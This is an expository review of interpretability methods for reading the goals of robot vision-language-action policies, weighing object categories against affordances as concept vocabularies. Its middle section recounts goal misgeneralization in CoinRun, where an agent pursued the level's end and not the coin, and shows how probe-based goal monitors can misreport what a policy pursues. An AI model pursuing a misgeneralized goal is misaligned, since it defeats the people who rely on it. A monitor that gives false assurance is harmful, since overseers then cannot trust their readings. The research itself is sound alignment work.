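# Choosing concepts for reading the goals of robots and other embodied agents

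## Robot policies, their goals and the tools for reading them

A robot policy is a learned function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Engineers train them on recorded demonstrations, so the robot's goal isn't written in the code. To find it, researchers examine the network's internal activity, but they first have to decide which concepts to look for. They usually choose object categories such as "mug" or "ketchup", which apply to a thing regardless of what anyone does with it. Theories of perception and action offer other candidates, and it is far from obvious that object categories are the best choice.

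A robot arm above a table with a bottle of ketchup, a carton of milk and a basket is told to put the milk in the basket, and does so. A goal is an outcome that behaviour keeps bringing about when the circumstances and the means change. The goal here would be to have the milk in the basket, though most onlookers would loosely say it was the milk. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that the agent holds before and while it acts. A motor program is a stored pattern of movement that runs in much the same way whatever its outcome. It is neither a goal nor an intention, but in a single run it can look like both.

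"Its goal is the milk" is correct, even as shorthand, only if some state inside the policy depends on which object is the milk, even after the carton moves, and would be different if the instruction named the ketchup. The arm's movements must also depend on that state, so that the arm reaches for the carton wherever it is. One successful run is little evidence of this, because a policy that reaches for the middle of the table or replays a recorded path would produce the same run.

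Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, found policies that behave much like this. Li tested four VLAs on ten simulated tasks of the milk-in-the-basket form, five with the target at the centre of the scene and five with it in the top-right corner. Li then gave the cream cheese instruction in every centre task and the alphabet soup instruction in every corner task. The policies still delivered the task's original target in 86 to 99 percent of runs, even though the cream cheese and soup stood elsewhere on the table. When Li moved the targets to a third place, success fell to zero for all four models, because the arm went to the old spot, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

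### From instruction to movement

A VLA first turns its inputs into tokens, the units that a transformer processes, each with its own vector of numbers. A pretrained visual encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the picture, and a second, much smaller network maps these vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The instruction's tokens are words and pieces of words. The picture and instruction tokens form one sequence, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from other tokens. This running vector is called the residual stream, and most of the tools described below operate on it.

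Models differ in how they output movements. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, outputs them as tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers for the displacement and rotation of the hand and the state of the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes how training divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin to one of the least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary. The model then generates a movement the way a chatbot generates a sentence. The arm carries it out, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second.

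Other VLAs leave this last step to an action expert, a separate part that generates a whole stretch of movement as continuous numbers. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out the training method, flow matching. Let $x_1$ be a stretch of demonstrated movement and $x_0$ random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1,

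$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the expert learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the movement, given $x_t$, $t$ and the vision-language part's encoding of the scene. At run time it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a movement. The expert has no camera of its own. Whatever it gets about the milk comes through the vision-language part, so a researcher has two places to look for the milk and may find different things in each.

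Four model families with action experts recur in this research. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a pretrained vision-language model to a flow-matching expert. Its successor π0.5 has about three billion parameters, and its expert attends to the vision-language part at every layer. SmolVLA is smaller, with 450 million parameters, and its expert alternates between attending to the vision-language part and to its own action tokens. GR00T, NVIDIA's family of models for humanoid robots, has an action module that takes in the scene through dedicated cross-attention layers.

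Most of the experiments take place in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of 130 tasks with fifty human demonstrations each (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Its LIBERO-Object suite has ten tasks in which the arm must put a named grocery in a basket, and the task list in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) includes both the milk and the ketchup. LIBERO defines a task's goal as a predicate $g$, such as In(milk, basket), that equals 1 when the simulated world's state satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues write that for a ketchup task a robot "must understand the concept ketchup". The predicate cannot test this, because it depends only on where the bottle ends up and not on how the policy selected it.

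### Four tools and their limits

A linear probe is the simplest instrument. Let $x$ be the activity at some layer, often averaged over tokens. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the probe as

$$\hat{y} = W^\top x + b,$$

and choose $W$ and $b$ to make the total error between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and a set of labels $y_i$ as small as possible. For the milk case the labels might be 1 in runs where the arm should fetch the milk and 0 in runs where it should fetch the ketchup. High accuracy would show that the layer's activity differs between the two in a way that a weighted sum can pick up. It would not show what the difference consists in. The instruction contains a different word, the table has a different layout in each LIBERO-Object task, and the target may stand in a different place. Any of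 these would do, and ruling them out takes controls.

A probe also does not show that the policy uses what the probe finds. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes that recovered the type of prompt from the late layers of every language-capable model they tested, with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. A probe can also score well by recovering information the model received as input. Buurmeijer and colleagues recovered the hand's position from four VLAs with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, but most of these models can receive the arm's own position readings as input. Upcoming movements, which no model receives, were harder to recover.

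A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to train. It is a second network that rewrites the activity $x$ as a few active features from a large dictionary and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them. In the common "TopK" version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Grant and colleagues used $k = 64$ and dictionaries four or eight times as wide as the activity itself. An SAE can turn up a pattern that nobody thought to label, but a faithful-looking reconstruction can still lose what matters for action. When Grant and colleagues averaged over π0.5's fifty action tokens, their SAEs accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance, and running the policy on the rebuilt activity cut its success from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. They also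 point out that steering one feature cannot separate an object from the place where it stood in training, since the two vary together in every learned feature.

Steering changes a model's activity along a chosen direction while it runs, for instance $x \leftarrow x + \alpha W$, where $W$ comes from a probe and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike probing, it tests whether changing the activity changes behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues offered a real arm running π0.5 a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender. The arm chose the banana in 52 percent of runs without steering and in all fifty runs with it, so steering along this direction was enough to determine the choice. It is less clear what the direction represents. Unless the banana and the fork swap places often enough, it could equally well represent "banana" or "the left side of the table". A direction that can change behaviour when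 steered may also have little influence on the model's unsteered behaviour.

Activation injection is the bluntest of these tools. The researcher records the activity $H^A$ at layer $\ell$ while the policy carries out task A, and pastes it in at each time step $t$ while the same policy faces task B:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}.$$

Grant and colleagues did this with the action expert of π0.5 in 1,968 episodes. By their main measure, the movements followed task A in 99.6 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent for SmolVLA. They argue that a policy with a concept of the task would have used the new scene to find its object, and that π0.5 instead runs a motor program tied to fixed coordinates.

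The inference from this striking number is weaker than it looks. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an expert with eighteen layers, which are the last two if the count starts at zero. By that point the network has almost finished turning the scene into a movement, so overwriting all fifty action positions leaves the new scene little chance to affect the output. Even a policy with a good concept of milk in its earlier layers would probably replay the old path. Their test on a physical arm also supports this. After they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the policy went to the recorded position in all 50 injected runs, but went to the object when nothing was injected. The experiment does establish that the late activity is enough to produce a particular path in space, since random vectors of the same size almost never had this effect.

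All four tools came to robotics from research on language models, and applying them to robot policies takes extra care. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven properties of language models that the methods rely on, such as a single forward pass per output, and finds that VLAs lack two to six of them, depending on the design. The tools still produce plausible numbers when these properties are missing, even if it is unclear what the numbers measure. For example, a flow-matching expert runs several times for each stretch of movement, so "the activity at layer 17" is ambiguous unless we also specify which run or runs it refers to.

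### Concept vocabularies

A concept vocabulary is the set of concepts a researcher allows when describing what a network represents. Every probe needs one to supply its labels $y_i$. If nobody labels the moments when the carton is within the gripper's reach, no probe will show that the policy represents reachability. With an SAE, the researcher chooses the concepts later, when naming the features. Grant and colleagues named theirs by comparing activity in tasks that contain a given concept with activity in tasks that lack it. This gave 79 concepts about motion, objects and space. Even injection, which uses no labels, needs somebody to score the result. Grant and colleagues' main score compares the direction of the arm's actions with those of the two original tasks, so it can describe the result only in terms of movement.

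The main candidates, applied to the milk, are these:

| Vocabulary | A possible label | A change that alters the label |
|---|---|---|
| Object categories | The target is a milk carton | Ketchup takes the carton's place |
| Places | The target is at the table's centre | The carton slides ten centimetres |
| Affordances | This gripper can close around it | The carton is too wide for the gripper |
| Movement quantities | The hand is about to drop two centimetres | The arm starts from below |
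| Events and phases | The gripper has just closed | The run moves on to carrying |
| Outcomes | The milk ends up in the basket | The carton falls on the way |

An affordance here is an action that a thing or place makes possible for an agent with particular abilities, so the same carton can have different affordance labels for different robots.

Designers of VLAs already build several of these vocabularies into their systems. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) counts eight formats in which such systems pass information from the instruction towards the motors, including affordances, trajectories and goal states. These descriptions are therefore workable for control, but a network that wasn't designed around them may not learn to use them. An ordinary LIBERO scene is a poor test of whether it does, because the milk is in its usual spot and is also the object the hand is about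 to move to. Probes for the object's identity, its usual position and the hand's next target could all score well.

### Why success is not enough

Reading a VLA's goals matters even to someone who only wants the task done, partly because a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the VLA will succeed when the scene changes. Many VLAs succeed at LIBERO tasks more than 90 percent of the time. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target starts in the same place in all fifty standard scenes. π0.5 and another VLA, X-VLA, both succeed in about 98 percent of those scenes. When the researchers shifted the target by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only positions at which a third model usually succeeded, π0.5 succeeded 89.5 percent of the time and X-VLA 22.1 percent.

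Failures are hard to interpret as well. An arm that fumbles the milk and an arm that smoothly delivers the ketchup both score zero, though only the first looks like an arm with the right goal. A failure may also come from how often the policy receives new images rather than from what the network represents. By default, π0.5 carries out fifty actions before it takes in a new image, which in LIBERO is two and a half seconds of movement. Ide and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 40.2 percent of the shifted placements with this setting. The 89.5 percent came from giving it a new image after every ten actions.

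Experiments with altered instructions seem at first to contradict each other. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced an instruction to fetch salad dressing with a string of random letters, and the arm still fetched the dressing. With the bottle removed, the arm grasped at the air. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the named target to another object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original target. But when Ide and colleagues swapped instructions in another suite, LIBERO-Goal, every model they tested completed the newly requested task in 75.8 to 98.8 percent of episodes and never the original one.

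The scenes probably explain most of the difference. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout, so a policy must use the instruction to do well in training, whereas in LIBERO-Object the layout reveals the task. Grant and colleagues found that with an empty instruction, π0.5 still succeeds in 31.6 percent of LIBERO-Object runs but in only 5.8 percent of LIBERO-Goal runs. Even the good result leaves the question about goals open, since the instruction could just be selecting one of ten stored paths.

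Li's findings may not hold for policies trained with newer methods. *RageVLA* (2026) reports a policy with an overall success rate of 65 percent on the altered tasks of LIBERO-PRO, where the earlier models it can be compared with reach at most 25 percent. A policy that only replayed paths from training would mostly fail when the objects have moved.

How a robot succeeds also matters. Buurmeijer and colleagues had an arm running π0.5 pick up a mug full of coffee. The arm picked up the mug every time, but in 86 percent of the runs it held the mug by the rim, with a gripper finger in the coffee.

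## Object categories as names for what a robot pursues

The habit of describing a network's insides with words like "milk" and "ketchup" comes from computer vision. Researchers there already had large collections of pictures whose contents people had labelled, and they could use the same labels to ask what each part of a network responds to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this into a measurement. They merged five such collections into a dataset called Broden, which labels 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene and 234 kinds of part, along with some materials, textures and colours. For each unit $k$ of an image network, they marked the regions $M_k(x)$ of every picture $x$ where the unit's activity was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared these with the regions $L_c(x)$ that carried the label for a concept $c$:

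$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counted as a detector for the concept if this overlap was above 0.04. That threshold is low, but changing it left the ranking of networks much the same.

Each Broden label corresponds to an English word, and Bau and colleagues dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top" when they merged the collections. They also point out that a unit won't score well if the concept it matches is missing from the dataset. These omissions matter little for a network that names pictures, but they matter for a robot arm, which has to tell left from right.

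Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, loosened the restriction by letting researchers define a concept with their own examples. To define "striped", a researcher collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activity at layer $l$. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. The next step is to ask whether moving the activity in this direction would change the output:

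$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l,$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h_{l,k}$ is the network's score for class $k$, such as "zebra". If $S$ is positive for most zebra pictures, stripes push the network towards answering "zebra". Because even a random set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts with inconsistent results.

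Unlike a plain linear probe, this method also tests whether the concept affects the output. It could handle any concept that pictures can illustrate, including "graspable", but Kim and colleagues tried it on colours, textures, objects, gender and race. They took many of the pictures from Broden and from ImageNet, another labelled collection. Later researchers, whose work Wulff and Cangelosi review, found neurons in vision-language models that respond to the same concept in pictures and in words. Others applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

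### The case for object names

Object categories are useful names for what a robot pursues. Every instruction in LIBERO-Object has the form "pick up the [target] and place it in the basket", so only the object's name varies. Someone who asks for the milk wants to know whether the robot is going for the milk, and would have to translate an answer given in gripper widths or table coordinates back into objects.

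People can also check object labels by eye. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels that other people had written. An equally simple check for "within this gripper's reach" is hard to imagine, since the answer depends on an arm that may not be in the picture.

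The pretrained models inside VLAs also encode categories. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. When they moved a wine bottle in the scene, attention from the bottle's name shifted to its new location. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that before π0.5 is fine-tuned on LIBERO, its activity on the instruction tokens clusters by the named object, regardless of the scene.

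A name in the instruction is much weaker evidence. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on tabletop tasks with the instructions masked. The policy succeeded in 44.6 percent of runs on 24 benchmark tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for one that received the instructions. A policy can evidently do almost as well without the name, so we can't assume it uses the name when the instruction includes it.

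### The argument against them

The case against reading goals from object categories goes roughly as follows:

1. A probe for a robot's goal should find whatever controls which outcome the robot brings about.
2. A probe can read an object's identity from a network even when that identity does not control the robot's behaviour.
3. Therefore, reading an object's identity from a network does not reveal the robot's goal.

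The definition of a goal nearly implies that a goal probe should track control, but this requirement is a little too strict. A driver who means to stop at the shop may take the usual turn towards home out of habit, and we wouldn't say that the driver never meant to stop. A better requirement is that the probe track a state that controls behaviour or would do so if nothing stronger interfered.

An object's identity can be readable in a network without controlling the network's behaviour, and the video game CoinRun provided an early example. In CoinRun, a small figure starts at the left of a level, dodges buzzsaws and enemies, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network that failed only about one level in 200, then studied what one of its middle layers responds to. They found features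 for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and various walls and platforms. The network also estimates its chance of finishing the level, and the coin feature seemed to matter to this estimate, which once jumped from 95 to 98 percent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. From this evidence, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the network was pursuing the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks of this kind with the coin in its usual place and then moved the coin. The figure still dodged the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues' published network did the same in the altered levels.

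The estimate of success also followed the wrong thing. Across 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. It didn't match the figure's movements either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the figure ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes what the figure pursued better than "reach the wall", and much better than "get the coin".

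Object categories can still pick out what controls a network's behaviour, as "buzzsaw" did in the same game. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network's weights to blind it to the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, with no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. The network also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, since it lost 32.2 percent of levels to them when the researchers made them invisible. They reported no such edit for the coin. If they had removed the coin feature and the figure had still run to the end, they might have found the problem without moving anything.

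The network could learn to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the original result, then spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level. That agent went for coins anywhere in a level, so "it's after the coin" looks like the right description of it.

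### Changing the requested object

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported a similar test on robot policies, but they changed the instruction and left the objects in place. For example, an arm that had learned to fetch the ketchup from a particular arrangement had to fetch the milk, which stood in plain view. They used the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, each with six possible targets (the original and five others within the arm's reach). They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which learn to predict upcoming video as well as movements. They also tested the VLAs on a physical robot in six scenes with six objects each.

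| Policy | Went for the new target (%) | Delivered it (%) | Went for the original target (%) | Delivered it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

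In simulation, the arms handled objects competently but headed for the wrong one in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of runs. They headed for the object named in the instruction in 0.5 to 13.0 percent.

The instruction still had some effect on the policies, though its form apparently mattered far more than the object it named. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent, and GR00T's from 98.5 to 52.8. When they replaced only the object nouns with random ones, success stayed at 96.6 percent for π0.5 and 94.4 percent for GR00T.

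They then tested whether the two VLAs represented the requested object internally. They averaged the activity at a given layer over the instruction's tokens for each of the 60 combinations of scene and target, and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict which object the instruction named. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out combinations, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned. So if the instruction named the milk but the arm picked up the ketchup, such a probe would still predict "milk".

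Fine-tuning did change how the networks arrange this information. Jiang and colleagues split the instruction activity into twelve components and measured how much of each component's variation only the target could explain and how much only the scene could. From the second layer onwards, all twelve depended more on the scene and less on the target after fine-tuning. This fits the arms' behaviour, but the researchers caution that it doesn't establish the cause.

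The same failure occurs with objects other than groceries and baskets. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,000 starting states of a two-armed robot simulation, asking for a different object in the scene each time. Ten policies followed every instruction for a given state in only 3.9 percent of cases, whereas choosing without regard to the instruction would have given 16 percent. An agent built on GPT-6 achieved 88 percent, so the instructions were possible to follow. Two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour.

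Wulff and Cangelosi, also in October 2026, asked which words in an instruction affect the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 generate. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in one of five ways. They used a synonym or a more general word, reversed a direction such as "left", named an object absent from the scene, or deleted the instruction altogether. At each layer of the action expert they then estimated how much the prediction error would change if the activity there were what the original instruction produces. The estimate is

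$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M},$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ under each instruction and $\mathcal{M}$ is the error relative to the demonstrated movement. Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as using a synonym.

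This seems to be further evidence against object names, but it is weak for π0.5. The estimates for that model barely correlated with the effects that Wulff and Cangelosi measured when they actually swapped the activity (0.089, against 0.946 for GR00T), so its ranking of words is unreliable. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never ran the robot, so their results show influence on movement but not correct use of the instruction. A noun that matches nothing on the table is also an odd test of whether a policy uses nouns to find things, since the policy may rely on the scene instead. Jiang and colleagues compared the names of visible and absent objects in one successful run per model, and the visible object's name changed the intermediate movement predictions more.

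### Wrong site or wrong vocabulary?

These results are strong evidence that a probe can read an object's identity even when that identity doesn't control behaviour, so reading an identity doesn't reveal the goal. They don't show that object categories are the wrong concepts to look for, because the same argument would apply to any concept that a probe reads from a place with little influence on the arm.

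Jiang and colleagues probed the instruction tokens, so their probes may only have recovered a word that the network had just received. Control tasks for probes exist partly to catch such cases. If the instructions had said "take the nearest thing" and "take the farthest thing", a probe on the same tokens would probably have recovered distance just as well, and we would have learned just as little about the arm's goal. The problem may therefore be where the researchers placed the probe.

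In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to image patches. They compared a world-action model that mostly ignored instructions with a version further trained on scenes where different instructions call for different actions. This training raised success on new scenes from 11.05 to 47.76 percent. For each patch that showed a candidate object, the probe had to predict whether that object was the requested one. Averaged over layers and sites, its accuracy was 51.5 percent in the original model, where guessing gives 50, and 77.5 percent in the retrained one. At the image patches, then, the requested object was easier to read from the model that followed instructions better.

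They also found that the original model's weak signal could control behaviour once they strengthened it. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B. Let $\Delta_A$ be the difference between the activity at A's patches and at B's when the instruction names A, and $\Delta_B$ the same difference when it names B. Then

$$I = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}$$

isolates the instruction's contribution, because anything due to the objects' appearance or to the model's habits is the same under both instructions and cancels out. Amplifying $I$ at the requested object's patches, with no further training, raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 percent. Shifting the habit's contribution onto the requested object worked about as well, at 50.8 percent. Ji and colleagues conclude that the instruction and the habit compete and that the habit usually wins, much as it does for the driver who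 misses the shop.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict inside π0.5. An object's name can affect the arm by two routes. The image tokens attend to the instruction and pass information on to the action expert, and the action tokens can also attend to the instruction directly. In 200 runs with the target moved, the arm reached it 29 times. That number fell to zero when the researchers stopped the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and rose to 64 when they stopped the action tokens from doing so instead. The name was helping the arm find the object through the image tokens, while the direct route pulled the arm back to where the object had stood in training.

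The two studies of π0.5 don't fully agree. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, it mostly went for the scene's original target. Zhang and colleagues also requested a different object in an unchanged scene, but π0.5 mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training. Li's division of the LIBERO-Object tasks has only two target positions, so the original target can be standing where the newly named object stood in training. Some runs in which π0.5 seems to ignore the new name may therefore be responses to it. This may not explain the whole disagreement, but it makes the table above weaker evidence that the policy pursues the original object.

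It is also odd to reject object categories on this evidence, because the evidence is itself about objects. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the instruction asks for the BBQ sauce and the arm takes the tomato sauce. The label "the object named in the instruction" fails here, but a researcher could instead label each run with the object that the arm goes on to grasp, and the probe would still use object categories. The two labels agree when a policy follows instructions. *APT* (2026) reports a policy that went for the requested object in 82 percent of runs on one generalisation suite, compared with 62 percent for π0.5. In runs where the policy goes for the requested object, "it's going for the milk" may be a good description.

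The evidence does rule out inferring a robot's goal from a readable object name alone. A monitor built on Jiang and colleagues' probes would have reported the requested object in nearly every run, including the large majority in which the arm went for something else. Ji and colleagues' results suggest looking at the image patches instead, but their probe may not have found a category there. It used the same weights for every object, and its label recorded only whether a patch belonged to the requested object, so a red cup and a green cup would get the same label whenever the instruction named them. By that stage, the model may have already used the name to mark part of the image as the place to reach.

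## Affordances and how they differ from categories

"The place to reach" describes what the arm can do at that spot, not the kind of object there, so it would apply equally well to a cup, a carton or a light switch. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for such possibilities in the 1960s, and wrote about them in a 1977 essay and a chapter of his last book in 1979. In the chapter, *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill".

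Gibson's first example is a surface that affords support. It has to be nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure each of these properties in ordinary units, but whether the surface affords support also depends on which animal is to stand on it. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If a supporting surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, and that height differs between a child and an adult. Likewise, a hand can grasp an object if two opposite surfaces are closer together than the hand's span, so a five-inch cube affords grasping but a ten-inch cube doesn't.

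Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances without first classifying the object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. None of these is the one correct name for it, and somebody who wants to throw it doesn't need one. On Gibson's account, the surrounding surfaces structure the light that reaches the eye, and some patterns in that light stay constant as the observer moves. If one of these patterns is specific to things that are good to sit on, an animal that picks it up has perceived the affordance without first deciding that the thing is a chair.

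A creature could almost certainly respond to an affordance without having the category. Whether animals normally do so is a separate question, but Gibson claimed that infants notice what an object affords before they notice its colour and form. Even if that is true of infants, it may be false of a VLA, which, unlike an infant, starts with a network trained on captioned pictures. It could well recognise an object as a bottle before working out where to grip it.

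An affordance isn't a goal, either. Kurt Koffka, a psychologist and former colleague of Gibson's, argued that a postbox invites us to post a letter only when we have one to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting whether or not we need to post anything. Likewise, the milk and the ketchup both afford grasping, whichever of them the instruction names. A probe that detects "graspable" at the carton has found one of the arm's options, but reading the goal also requires finding which option the policy has selected.

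### Dispositions, relations and forms of life

Gibson wrote that an affordance is both physical and psychical "yet neither", and later writers disagreed about what kind of thing that could be. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, divide the later accounts into those that place affordances in the environment and those that place them in the system that an animal and its environment form.

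*Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, 1981) placed affordances in the environment, as dispositions. Sugar is soluble even when dry, but it dissolves only in water. Likewise, a stair's climbability shows only when the stair meets an animal with a matching disposition, which Turvey and others call an effectivity. Turvey gave exact conditions in 1992. Let $X$ be a stair with property $p$ and $Z$ a person with property $q$. Then $p$ is an affordance of $X$, and $q$ is the effectivity of $Z$ that complements it, if $X$ and $Z$ combined have a third property $r$, here the climbing, that neither has alone, and the combination has neither $p$ nor $q$.

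Anthony Chemero objected that dispositions never fail in the right conditions, whereas animals do. Sugar in warm water always dissolves, but a good climber sometimes trips on an easy stair. Chemero therefore put abilities, which can fail, in place of the animal's dispositions, and made the affordance a relation between an ability and a feature of the situation:

$$\text{Affords-}\varphi(\text{feature},\ \text{ability}),$$

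where $\varphi$ is a behaviour such as climbing. Lobo and colleagues see a cost in this. The relation now involves a norm, since abilities can go right or wrong, and it is hard to reconcile a norm with the natural laws that were supposed to connect affordances to the light.

In 2014, Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein proposed another relational account, in which affordances depend on the abilities available in a form of life. A form of life is the shared practices of a kind of animal or a community, in which individuals take part with more or less skill. A printed page therefore affords reading in a literate society, even if one of its members hasn't learned to read. Gibson's earlier postbox example is similar, because a postbox affords posting only to people "in a community with a postal system".

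These accounts would lead to different labels for a robot. Suppose the gripper fits around the carton but drops it once in ten tries. On Turvey's account, some hidden difference in the conditions must explain the failure. On Chemero's, the carton affords grasping all ten times, and the arm fails once. On Rietveld and Kiverstein's, one could argue that the carton affords grasping even when the gripper has jammed, because people pick up cartons every day. I think Chemero's account suits probing best, because it separates the scene from the robot's abilities, which an experimenter can change independently, and it allows for the failures that every real policy produces.

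### Stairs and leg length

The best-known evidence that people judge their surroundings in proportion to their bodies comes from three experiments on stairs by Warren, in *Perceiving affordances* (1984). In one, a group of short people and a group of tall people looked at steps of different heights and judged whether they could climb them. The height that each group judged climbable half the time was greater for the tall group, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided it by leg length. People accepted steps up to about 0.88 of their leg length, so someone with 80-centimetre legs would accept steps up to about 70 centimetres high. According to *Climbability*, a short summary of the work, Warren calculated leg length as standing height minus sitting height.

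A simple model of the body predicts this limit. If $L$ is the length of the leg, $L_1$ that of the upper leg and $L_2$ that of the lower leg, the highest climbable step is

$$R_c = L + L_1 - L_2.$$

When a person stands on one leg with the other thigh raised straight up, the hip is at height $L$, the raised knee is $L_1$ above the hip, and the foot hangs $L_2$ below the knee. The highest step the foot can reach is therefore $R_c = L + L_1 - L_2$. If the thigh and lower leg add up to the full leg length $L$, then $R_c = 2L_1$, so a limit of $0.88L$ corresponds to a thigh that makes up 44 percent of the leg.

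Warren also measured the energy people use when climbing, and the step height that took the least energy predicted the height they preferred by eye. Later researchers applied the approach to other actions, and *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* (2024) mentions studies of catching an object, crossing a ditch and passing under a barrier.

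Warren's results show that people's judgement of whether they can climb a step depends on the ratio of its height to their leg length. This doesn't prove that they perceive climbability directly, as Gibson thought, because somebody who estimated the step in centimetres and compared it with a remembered leg length would give the same answers. Climbing ability also depends on strength and flexibility, which decline with age, so researchers had to add terms to the model to predict older people's limits.

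The method would also work on robots, regardless of who is right about direct perception. A researcher could train the same policy on two arms whose grippers open to different widths, then show each arm increasingly wide cartons. An internal signal that switches at the same carton width in both arms tracks width, while one that switches at the same ratio of carton width to gripper opening tracks something much closer to graspability.

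### Categories, properties, functions and appearances

Objects from different categories can share an affordance, as a couch and a rock ledge both afford sitting. Affordances can also differ within a category, since a particular gripper may be able to close around one milk carton but not another. Words like "seat", "handle" and "container" blur the distinction because they name things by their use, so a probe for "handle" may already be partly an affordance probe.

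A physical property of a carton, such as being seven centimetres wide, is the same for every robot, but whether the carton is graspable also depends on the gripper. If the gripper never changes, the graspable cartons may be exactly those narrower than some fixed width, and then changing the scene will never distinguish being graspable from being narrower than that width.

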